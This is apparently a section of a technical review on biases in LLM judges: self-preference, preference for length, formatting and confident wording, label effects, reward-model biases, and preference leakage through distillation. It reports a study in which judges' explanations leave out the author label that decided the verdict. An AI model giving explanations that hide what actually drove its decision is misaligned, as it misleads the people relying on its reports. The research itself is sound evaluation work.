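Pombal and colleagues also tested possible causes of the bias. The ratio rose with the length of the judge's own texts on HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, possibly because longer texts are harder to check. Predictability did not explain the bias. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, those with the lowest perplexity, the average ratio for nine open models was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench.

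Recognition made the biggest difference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for texts that the judges identified as their own and 0.72 for texts of their own that they did not. This fits the theory that recognition leads to preference, but under that theory, failing to recognise a text should only remove the favouritism and leave a ratio near 1. The judges were instead harsher on those texts than on other models' work, which suggests that they may identify texts as their own because they like them.

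On IFEval, self-preference was clearly weaker when the judges checked criteria separately or scored one text alone than when they compared two texts directly. Using a panel also reduced the bias. On GPT-5's own code, a majority vote of five judges from different model families, including GPT-5, lowered the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18.

### How far the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The judge in the worked example votes for its own text 75% of the time, though that text deserves to win only 70% of the time, and it picks its own text in 40% of the cases where that text is worse. Suppose it picks equally bad texts by other models 30% of the time.

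| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing its own worse text (checkable tasks) | 0.40 | 40% |
| Difference from the outside standard (*Beyond the Surface*) | 0.75 − 0.70 | 5 points |
| Excess over substitutes (Roytburg and colleagues) | 0.40 − 0.30 | 10 points |
| Ratio to other models' texts (rubric study) | 0.40 / 0.30 | 1.33 |

All four results are correct for the same judge. The last two come closest to what people usually mean by self-preference, because they compare the judge's mistakes on its own texts with its mistakes on others' texts. The excess measures how much the bias could change a ranking, while a ratio can be very large even when both error rates are tiny.

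The choice of measure also affects whether reasoning before the verdict appears to help. In the study with checkable answers, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning cut the rate at which Qwen2.5 32B chose its own wrong maths answers from 71% to 56%, and that a related model trained to reason at length did so 35% of the time. With the control for difficulty, the effect is mixed. Reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's excess on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5 14B's in maths from −2.8 to 18.4. The runs with reasoning included several times as many examples, so the figures with and without reasoning do not cover the same pairs.

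In the rubric study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on IFEval rose from 0.98 to about 1.6 with more reasoning, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Its bias may not have grown in absolute terms, because the ratio also rises if reasoning removes a larger share of a judge's mistakes about other models than of its mistakes about itself, even though both become rarer.

Some of the differences are real, because the same model can favour itself on one task and not on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers to general requests but was too lenient with its own code. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on LiveCodeBench and 0.71 on HealthBench. A single figure for a model's self-preference is therefore weak evidence of how it will judge a different kind of text.

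The two checkable benchmarks in the rubric study suggest that self-preference in faithfulness judging may depend on how hard an error is to check. Both benchmarks have objective criteria, but anyone can see whether a text contains commas, while predicting whether a program will pass a hidden test is hard. The bias was small on the first and sometimes very large on the second. Similarly, a judge can easily check a wrong date against a short source, but a subtle overstatement of a long report is harder to catch. None of these studies measured self-preference separately for easy and hard errors of faithfulness.

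## Preference for length, confident wording and labels

A judge's verdict can also depend on a text's length, formatting or tone, or on a label that says who wrote it. These influences are easier to test than self-preference, because researchers can change them without changing the facts. In nearly all the tests, judges decided which text was better overall. Only one test included a source document, and faithfulness was just part of what its judges assessed.

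### How researchers first measured the preference for length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased copy in front of the original, doubling the number of items. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical.

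Repetition is easy to notice, so GPT-4's good result did not establish whether it prefers longer answers in other cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates between models. Debaters told to write 200 or 300 words got higher ratings than those told to write 100, even though the shorter arguments were more truthful.

A judge's preference for longer answers can change a ranking because models differ greatly in how much they write. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on requests that needed only a word or a line in reply. The typical amount of unnecessary text differed about tenfold between models.

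AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for general requests, was open to length bias. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Developers could therefore raise a model's score just by telling it to write more.

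Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γₓ ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. φ measures how much extra length helps this model. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request x. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets d to 0 and averages the result over all requests.

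Suppose θ and the difficulty term add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of a win is σ(−0.4 + 0.76) = σ(0.36), or 59%. If the two answers were equally long, it would be σ(−0.4), or 40%.

The next table shows win rates when the researchers told models to be concise, gave no instruction about length, or asked for as much detail as possible.

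| Model and measure | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

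The adjustment removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but less of it for Claude 2.1. It also moved a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places in the ranking. The largest falls were among open models trained on human feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them to a judge that scored long answers higher.

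The new ranking agreed slightly better than the old one with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A developer could exploit a length adjustment by cutting answers short wherever the model did badly, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps φ close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

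The regression also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. A concise answer should be penalized for leaving out something the user needs, but the adjustment removes part of that penalty. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) separates a response's correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length, from the amount of information in it, which does. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information. Its proposed remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

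A preference for more information is often reasonable when judging which answer is more helpful, but it is a fault in a judge of faithfulness. Extra length does not make a summary more faithful, and it leaves more room for unsupported additions.

### Two audits with opposite results

Two audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether newer judges still prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a strong preference for them in three of five judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in 21 judges, including the same five.

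Soumik used 50 questions, each with a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is

share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer − share where it picks the shorter one.

A judge that picked the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times would score (36 − 14) / 50 = +0.44.

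Norman and colleagues took 2,391 pairs of unaltered MT-Bench answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The table compares the two results for the judges in both audits. It also includes a control test from Soumik's audit, in which one answer was complete and the other was cut short.

| Judge | Soumik: bias towards the longer answer | Soumik: complete answer preferred to a cut one | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
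|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

The highest correlation among all 21 judges was 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini. Norman and colleagues conclude that people who test judges with standard pairwise prompts no longer need to prioritize verbosity bias, but warn that other prompts or tasks might bring it back.

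The two measures can differ because ordinary answers vary in quality as well as length. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge wrongly picks the longer one in ten of those but is right about every other pair. It then picks the longer answer 50 times. Its verdicts don't correlate with length, even though its preference for length caused ten mistakes. Padded pairs avoid this problem because both answers are supposed to have the same content.

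The low correlations are puzzling even if the judges have no bias about length. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that on MT-Bench, length correlates strongly with win rate for both human annotators and GPT-4. The 21 judges agreed with people about 80% to 85% of the time when ties are left out, so their verdicts should correlate with length even if the judges ignore it. The correlation may be weaker between single answers than between whole models, but it would probably not shrink to 0.01.

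A calculation error is one possible cause. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. If the program swapped the answers but kept the original length difference, the results from the two orders would cancel out, and any consistent judge would get a correlation near zero. This is a guess, but anyone could check it with the individual verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release.

Soumik's test also has weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so picking the longer answer meant picking the unpadded one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and some may have explained the point better. Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, which could be chance unless Claude called a tie on most of the others.

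### What the cut answers add

The control paired 25 full answers of about 485 words with versions cut to about 182 words. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and Claude preferred it every time. Its slight preference for shorter text on the padded pairs was therefore not a general dislike of length.

The control is less informative about Llama and Gemini, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also score 100% on it. But such a judge would score +1 on the padded pairs, and Llama and Gemini scored well below that, so their verdicts depended on content as well as length.

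The two audits also differ on whether the order of the answers affects judges. Soumik measured position bias with identical answers and found almost none in any judge (at most 0.04). But judges in 2023 already had little trouble recognising identical answers as ties, so this test is weak evidence about answers that differ. Norman and colleagues tested ordinary answers and found a strong position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's five judges.

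### Formatting

In Soumik's audit, formatting usually biased the judges more than length or order did. Each of the 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges were given each pair in both orders. The bias score is calculated as before, and a positive score means a preference for markdown. The last column comes from a check on 30 of the pairs.

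| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Markdown chosen in 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | not measured | 57% |

Soumik writes that the bias towards formatting was larger than the bias towards length in every judge, but for Llama it was slightly smaller (+0.40 for formatting and +0.44 for length).

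The human comparison suggests that four of the judges favor markdown more than readers do. But the comparison was small, and its two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

The preference also depended on the topic. Claude chose markdown every time for maths and factual questions but had no overall preference for creative writing. GPT-4o's low average combines opposite preferences, for markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and against it in creative writing (−0.45). Part of the preference for markdown may be justified, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Thirty pairs are too few to compare judges with people topic by topic.

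Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging them. That seems sensible for judging faithfulness too, since bullet points do not change whether a source supports a statement.

### What the remedies achieved

Soumik compared nine strategies, one of which was a plain prompt with no remedy. The main results cover four remedies:

- judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts conflict
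- scoring five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before the verdict
- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- combining all three.

The table shows how often the judges matched the correct label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features.

| Judge | MT-Bench, no remedy | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, no remedy | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
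|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined remedy helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar. The treatment of ties explains much of this difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that turned conflicting verdicts into ties often matched them. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. Judging in both orders, with no other remedy, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%.

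Claude's gain on MT-Bench came instead from picking a winner more often. Its share of ties fell from 24% to 12% with the combined remedy.

Although the combined remedy improved agreement with people, the score for preferring longer answers rose in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.28, Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14, and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell, from +0.40 to +0.32. A prompt that lists completeness as a criterion may encourage judges to reward length. People on MT-Bench also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge can agree with them more often by favoring length too.

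Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined remedy slightly increased this preference in Claude and barely changed it in Gemini. No remedy reduced the preference for length in every judge.

### Labels, padding and confident wording in summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) came closest to testing faithfulness, because its judges saw a document along with two summaries of it. But the judges had to choose the summary that was "better overall", and the more detailed prompts listed accuracy as only one of four criteria, alongside completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far weaker than the judges on current leaderboards.

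The researchers built a collection of 1,000 summaries. In most tests, the two summaries being compared were paraphrases by the same model, so neither should have been preferred. Two annotators checked 100 pairs, and one rated 94 of them as ties while the other rated 92 as ties.

In one test, the researchers labeled the first summary as written by a language model and the second as written by an older kind of program that copies sentences from the document. They then swapped the labels, or replaced them with a badge that sounded credible but conveyed nothing about quality. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons each judge chose the first summary when it gave a verdict directly.

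| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Empty badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels changed the verdicts, but these counts do not show that the judges favored one label over the other. If they had, swapping the labels should have moved their choices to the second summary, but every judge still chose the first at least 750 times. In another table in the paper, swapping the labels moves verdicts in the opposite direction, which contradicts these counts. The safest conclusion is that adding any label can change a weak judge's verdicts when two summaries are about equally good.

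In two other tests, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its wording more confident without changing its facts. Each change moved between 4% and 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary, depending on the judge. After padding, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the change, for example by treating extra length as detail. After the confident rewrite, 48% to 67% did. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smallest shifts may be due to chance.

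Rewarding confident wording is a particular risk when judging faithfulness. Dropping a hedge such as "may" makes a summary more assertive but also unfaithful, so a judge that rewards confidence could prefer the summary with the error. This experiment did not measure how often that happens, because its rewrites were supposed to avoid such changes.

The study also measured how much explanations changed when labels were added but the verdict stayed the same. It used (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, where the cosine compares numerical representations of the two texts. The reported values, about 0.75 to 0.81, imply cosines of −0.5 to −0.62, which are implausible because two explanations of the same verdict should be fairly similar.

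### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues first tried telling the judges to assess the four criteria before choosing. This made the bias worse, with padding changing 9% to 14% of verdicts and confident wording changing 8% to 14%. Broad criteria such as fluency may have given the judges more reasons to reward the altered text.

Their own remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps.

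1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only those notes, which it may no longer change.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict.

With this method, padding and confident wording each changed at most 2% of verdicts. When the judges were shown swapped labels and then the correct ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts but only 5% to 22% of those made with the new method.

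The improvement came mainly from ties. Using the new method without labels, the judges called a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons. They never did so with the direct prompt, although it allowed ties. Ties were usually the right answer, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have scored even better. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method can detect a real difference, such as one wrong date. A fair test would include pairs in which one summary has a known error and the other is longer or more confidently worded.

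The first step resembles a useful faithfulness check, because a quotation lets a person verify the judge's reasoning. A similar requirement to quote made GPT-4o a stricter judge on FACTS Grounding.

### Explanations that leave out the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges' explanations reveal the influence of a label. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short creative pieces. The judges had no source document, so their verdicts concern general quality, including factual correctness for the Reddit answers.

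After each pair of texts, the prompt gave invented information about them, for instance that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label, and how many explanations mentioned the label. The table shows the results for dates.

| Judge | Factual: shift towards the newer text, in points | Factual: explanations that mention the date | Creative: shift towards the newer text, in points | Creative: explanations that mention the date |
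|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative writing, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. A shift of that size means that at least 71 of the 100 pairs got a different verdict when the labels were swapped, so the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs. At least 71 of the 200 explanations therefore left out the deciding factor. The others may not have needed to mention the date, because the label makes no difference to some verdicts.

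Labels about education had similar effects. Qwen3's choices in creative writing shifted by 74 points towards the author described as educated, and 13% of its explanations mentioned education. The judges also tended to prefer texts labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 7 points towards a human author over an unknown one on factual questions, and by 18 points towards a human expert.

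Ethnicity showed the opposite mismatch. Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Gender labels had little consistent effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned them. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label changed the verdict, and swapping the labels is a better test.

A judge that cannot check the facts has some reason to consider some of these labels, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. A judge of faithfulness has no such reason, because the source determines whether a statement is supported. The average shift was slightly smaller for factual answers (18 points) than for creative writing (23 points), where there is less to check. Labels might matter even less when the judge has a source, but Marioriyad and colleagues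 did not test that. The simplest precaution is to remove names, dates and other information about authors before a judge sees the texts.

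## Biases passed from one model to another in training

A judge's biases must come from its training, and they can enter in three main ways. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict large amounts of text and may pick up the habits and opinions in it. Developers then often train the model on human preferences, which include biases such as a liking for long answers. Many developers also train it on answers, labels or explanations written by another model, which may pass on that model's biases and mistakes. Most current judges have probably gone through all three, and their developers rarely publish the data, so a bias is hard to trace to one source.

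### Pretraining and human preferences

In *prior prejudice*, the UIUC Conversational AI Lab tested directly whether training documents can bias a judge. It gave a model extra training on documents about a fictional character. Favourable documents raised the model's later ratings and unfavourable ones lowered them. Because the character was fictional, the shift could not reflect real knowledge. Ordinary pretraining may have a weaker effect than this extra training on a narrow subject.

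In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, which are trained to predict human preference and whose scores developers use to train chatbots. The main test of length bias used school maths problems, so it concerned correctness rather than faithfulness. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct one, both roughly 180 words long, and a longer version of the correct answer, at about 480 words. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long.

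| Reward model | Short correct answer preferred | Long correct answer preferred | Short, bias removed | Long, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

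DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, strongly favoured long answers. The other four favoured short ones, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove a preference for length.

The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters were trained the same way but started from different models. Their accuracy fell by 13.9 and 7.5 points on the longer answers, so the starting model seems to matter, although that model may already have had further training after pretraining.

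To remove the bias, the researchers took the average internal activation for long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with length. They then removed that direction from each activation h:

h − (p · h) p.

This requires no retraining. It closed most of the gap in three of the newer models but only about a quarter in Skywork Llama 8B. DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell to about chance, so its 83.7% had come from length rather than an ability to recognise correct maths.

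The side effects were small on average. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 answers to a maths problem, their accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. But before the correction, AllenAI's model penalised long maths answers while tending to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench2. The correction strengthened the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2 from 0.37 to 0.44. Longer answers may deserve higher rewards there, but the result shows that a correction for one task can have an unwanted effect on another.

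Fein and colleagues also found that reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". This bias matters more for faithfulness, because a summariser trained on such rewards might learn to drop a "may" that was in its source. The researchers did not train any chatbots on these rewards, so this effect is plausible but not measured.

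### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because that model was trained on output from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the trained model a student of the model that produced its training data.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, the students, on each set of answers. The copies had only been pretrained before this, because versions already trained to follow instructions might have learned from other models' answers. The three original models then compared the students' answers in pairs, using general requests from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. They judged overall quality, not faithfulness.

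Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score for two teachers is

½ · [ (W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ].

In one AlpacaEval comparison, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, for an average of 54.05%. The score is therefore

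½ · (9.15 / 45.95 + 9.15 / 54.05) = 18.4%.

When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much better. If the students' averages were 20% and 80%, the score would be 28.6%.

| Student and teachers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral: GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
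| Mistral: GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral: Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen: GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen: GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen: Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or Gemini may be responsible for most of the bias. The score cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures only how far apart two judges are. Human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the annotators' choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, and Llama favoured its own least. These results cover only three teachers, so they are limited evidence that the problem is widespread.

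Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. They used Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with strong leakage.

| Relationship | What the researchers did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training answers | 19.3% |
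| Inheritance, different prompts | As above, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the original students | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the original students | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong when the judge's answers had passed through another model first. It was much weaker within a model family, but the low score for distant versions may partly reflect weaker judges. Two judges that guessed at random would each give every student a win rate of 50%, which would produce a score of 0.

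The score also depended on the type of training. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, and to −2.7% when the student's prompt merely included four of the teacher's answers. In a mixed dataset, the score rose with the share of answers from the teacher, and the researchers found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

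### Why removing the judge's own answers is not enough

No judge in this experiment evaluated its own answers. If a leaderboard uses GPT-4o as its judge and leaves GPT-4o out of the ranking, a small model trained on GPT-4o's answers can still benefit from writing in a similar style. The small model's name may not reveal the connection, and its developer may not disclose the training data.

This also complicates the control that Roytburg and colleagues used for self-preference, in which the judge votes on another model's inferior text. If that model had been trained on the judge's answers, its text might receive extra votes too, and the control would hide some of the bias. Leaving out models from the judge's own family would not solve this if the model trained on its answers came from a different family.

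The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers; their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, depending on the judge and the test. The answers did contain clues to which student wrote them, since a small trained classifier picked the right one of three students 82.4% of the time. The judges' low accuracy is evidence against recognition as the main cause of the bias here, and a preference for familiar style fits the results better.

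To test the role of style, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers. Removing distinctive style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change. Having one model rewrite every answer probably made them more alike in other ways too, so the experiment cannot show exactly which features mattered.

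The researchers also tried several remedies on answers that people had compared, including some by Vicuna and Alpaca, two students of GPT models. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the target model than wrongly rejected it. This figure was 17.8 with no remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. It fell to 7.3 when they estimated the bias on similar examples and subtracted it. According to the paper's appendix, each pair set a student's answer against one by GPT-4 itself, so these figures may include self-preference.

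The evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 model as judge, ranked three versions of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena's human voters did. But many other differences between the leaderboards could explain a shift of one or two places.

Preference leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on programming and writing. It may therefore be weaker when a judge checks faithfulness, but the researchers did not test this.

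### Faithfulness checkers trained by other models

Small faithfulness checkers often learn from larger models because human labels are expensive and annotators disagree. MiniCheck, for example, learned partly from documents that GPT-4 wrote. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer checker with 8 billion parameters that gives a verdict on a claim and an explanation.

The researchers trained it in four steps.

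1. They took public data from an earlier checker, FactCG. It included examples from an entailment dataset and synthetic pairs of documents and claims, all with labels.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, read part of this data and wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each example.
3. A program discarded examples where DeepSeek's verdict differed from the original label. It also removed explanations that did not make Llama 3.1 8B more confident in the correct label, and examples that did not help Llama on a varied set of other cases.
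4. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on what remained, then used reinforcement learning on the rest of the FactCG data. The model earned rewards for a correct verdict, the correct format, and an explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict.

FaithLens averaged an F1 of 86.4 on 12 datasets, compared with 84.4 for DeepSeek, 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Because FaithLens scored higher than its teacher, it cannot have inherited all of the teacher's mistakes.

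Keeping only the examples where DeepSeek's verdict matches the original label removes many errors, but not those the two share. Suppose 10% of the original labels are wrong and DeepSeek is wrong on 15% of the examples. If these errors are independent, both are wrong on 1.5% of the examples and both are right on 76.5%, so about 2% of the examples kept have wrong labels. If DeepSeek is instead wrong on half of the mislabelled examples, about 6% of those kept have wrong labels. This could happen if the model that produced the synthetic labels tends to make the same mistakes as DeepSeek.

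The filter also removes cases that DeepSeek gets wrong, which may include the subtle errors that a checker most needs to learn to detect. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can leave too many easy examples. The later reinforcement learning may partly correct this.

The main results do not show whether FaithLens inherited particular biases. FaithLens and DeepSeek both had their lowest scores on XSum summaries (79.0 and 76.8). But GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, scored only 72.7 on them, so these summaries are probably just hard to judge.

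FaithLens might also miss too many errors in text by DeepSeek or by models trained on its output. The preference leakage experiment makes this plausible, but it measured general quality, and its training data came from a model that had learned from the judge. FaithLens instead learned from a model whose text it may have to check. A direct test would compare how often FaithLens misses errors in DeepSeek's summaries with how often it misses equally difficult errors in summaries by unrelated models.

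Checkers with the same teacher may also make the same mistakes. Another small checker, ClearCheck, learned from Llama 3.1 405B, as did the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Agreement between them may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between checkers with different teachers, though this too is unmeasured.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured shared mistakes among judges of general quality. For each of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, a human annotator chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Some of the English tasks were news summaries, but none of the criteria covered faithfulness alone.

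The five best of twelve judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They agreed more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed.

Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, and a wrong label makes every correct judge appear wrong. In 57% of the cases where all five judges disagreed with the annotator, the judges chose a winner where the annotator saw a tie, which is often a smaller disagreement than choosing opposite winners.

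Judges from the same family agreed with one another about as much as other pairs did (kappa of 0.30 and 0.29), although two versions of Llama reached 0.64, so belonging to the same family does not explain the overlap. A shared preference for longer answers may explain some of it. Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. If judges learned this preference from people, they seem to have exaggerated it, though longer answers also differed in content.

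In nine of the twelve combinations tested, a judge favoured answers from its own model or family by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points compared with people and other judges. *Play Favorites* found a smaller bias of this kind in GPT and Claude judges.

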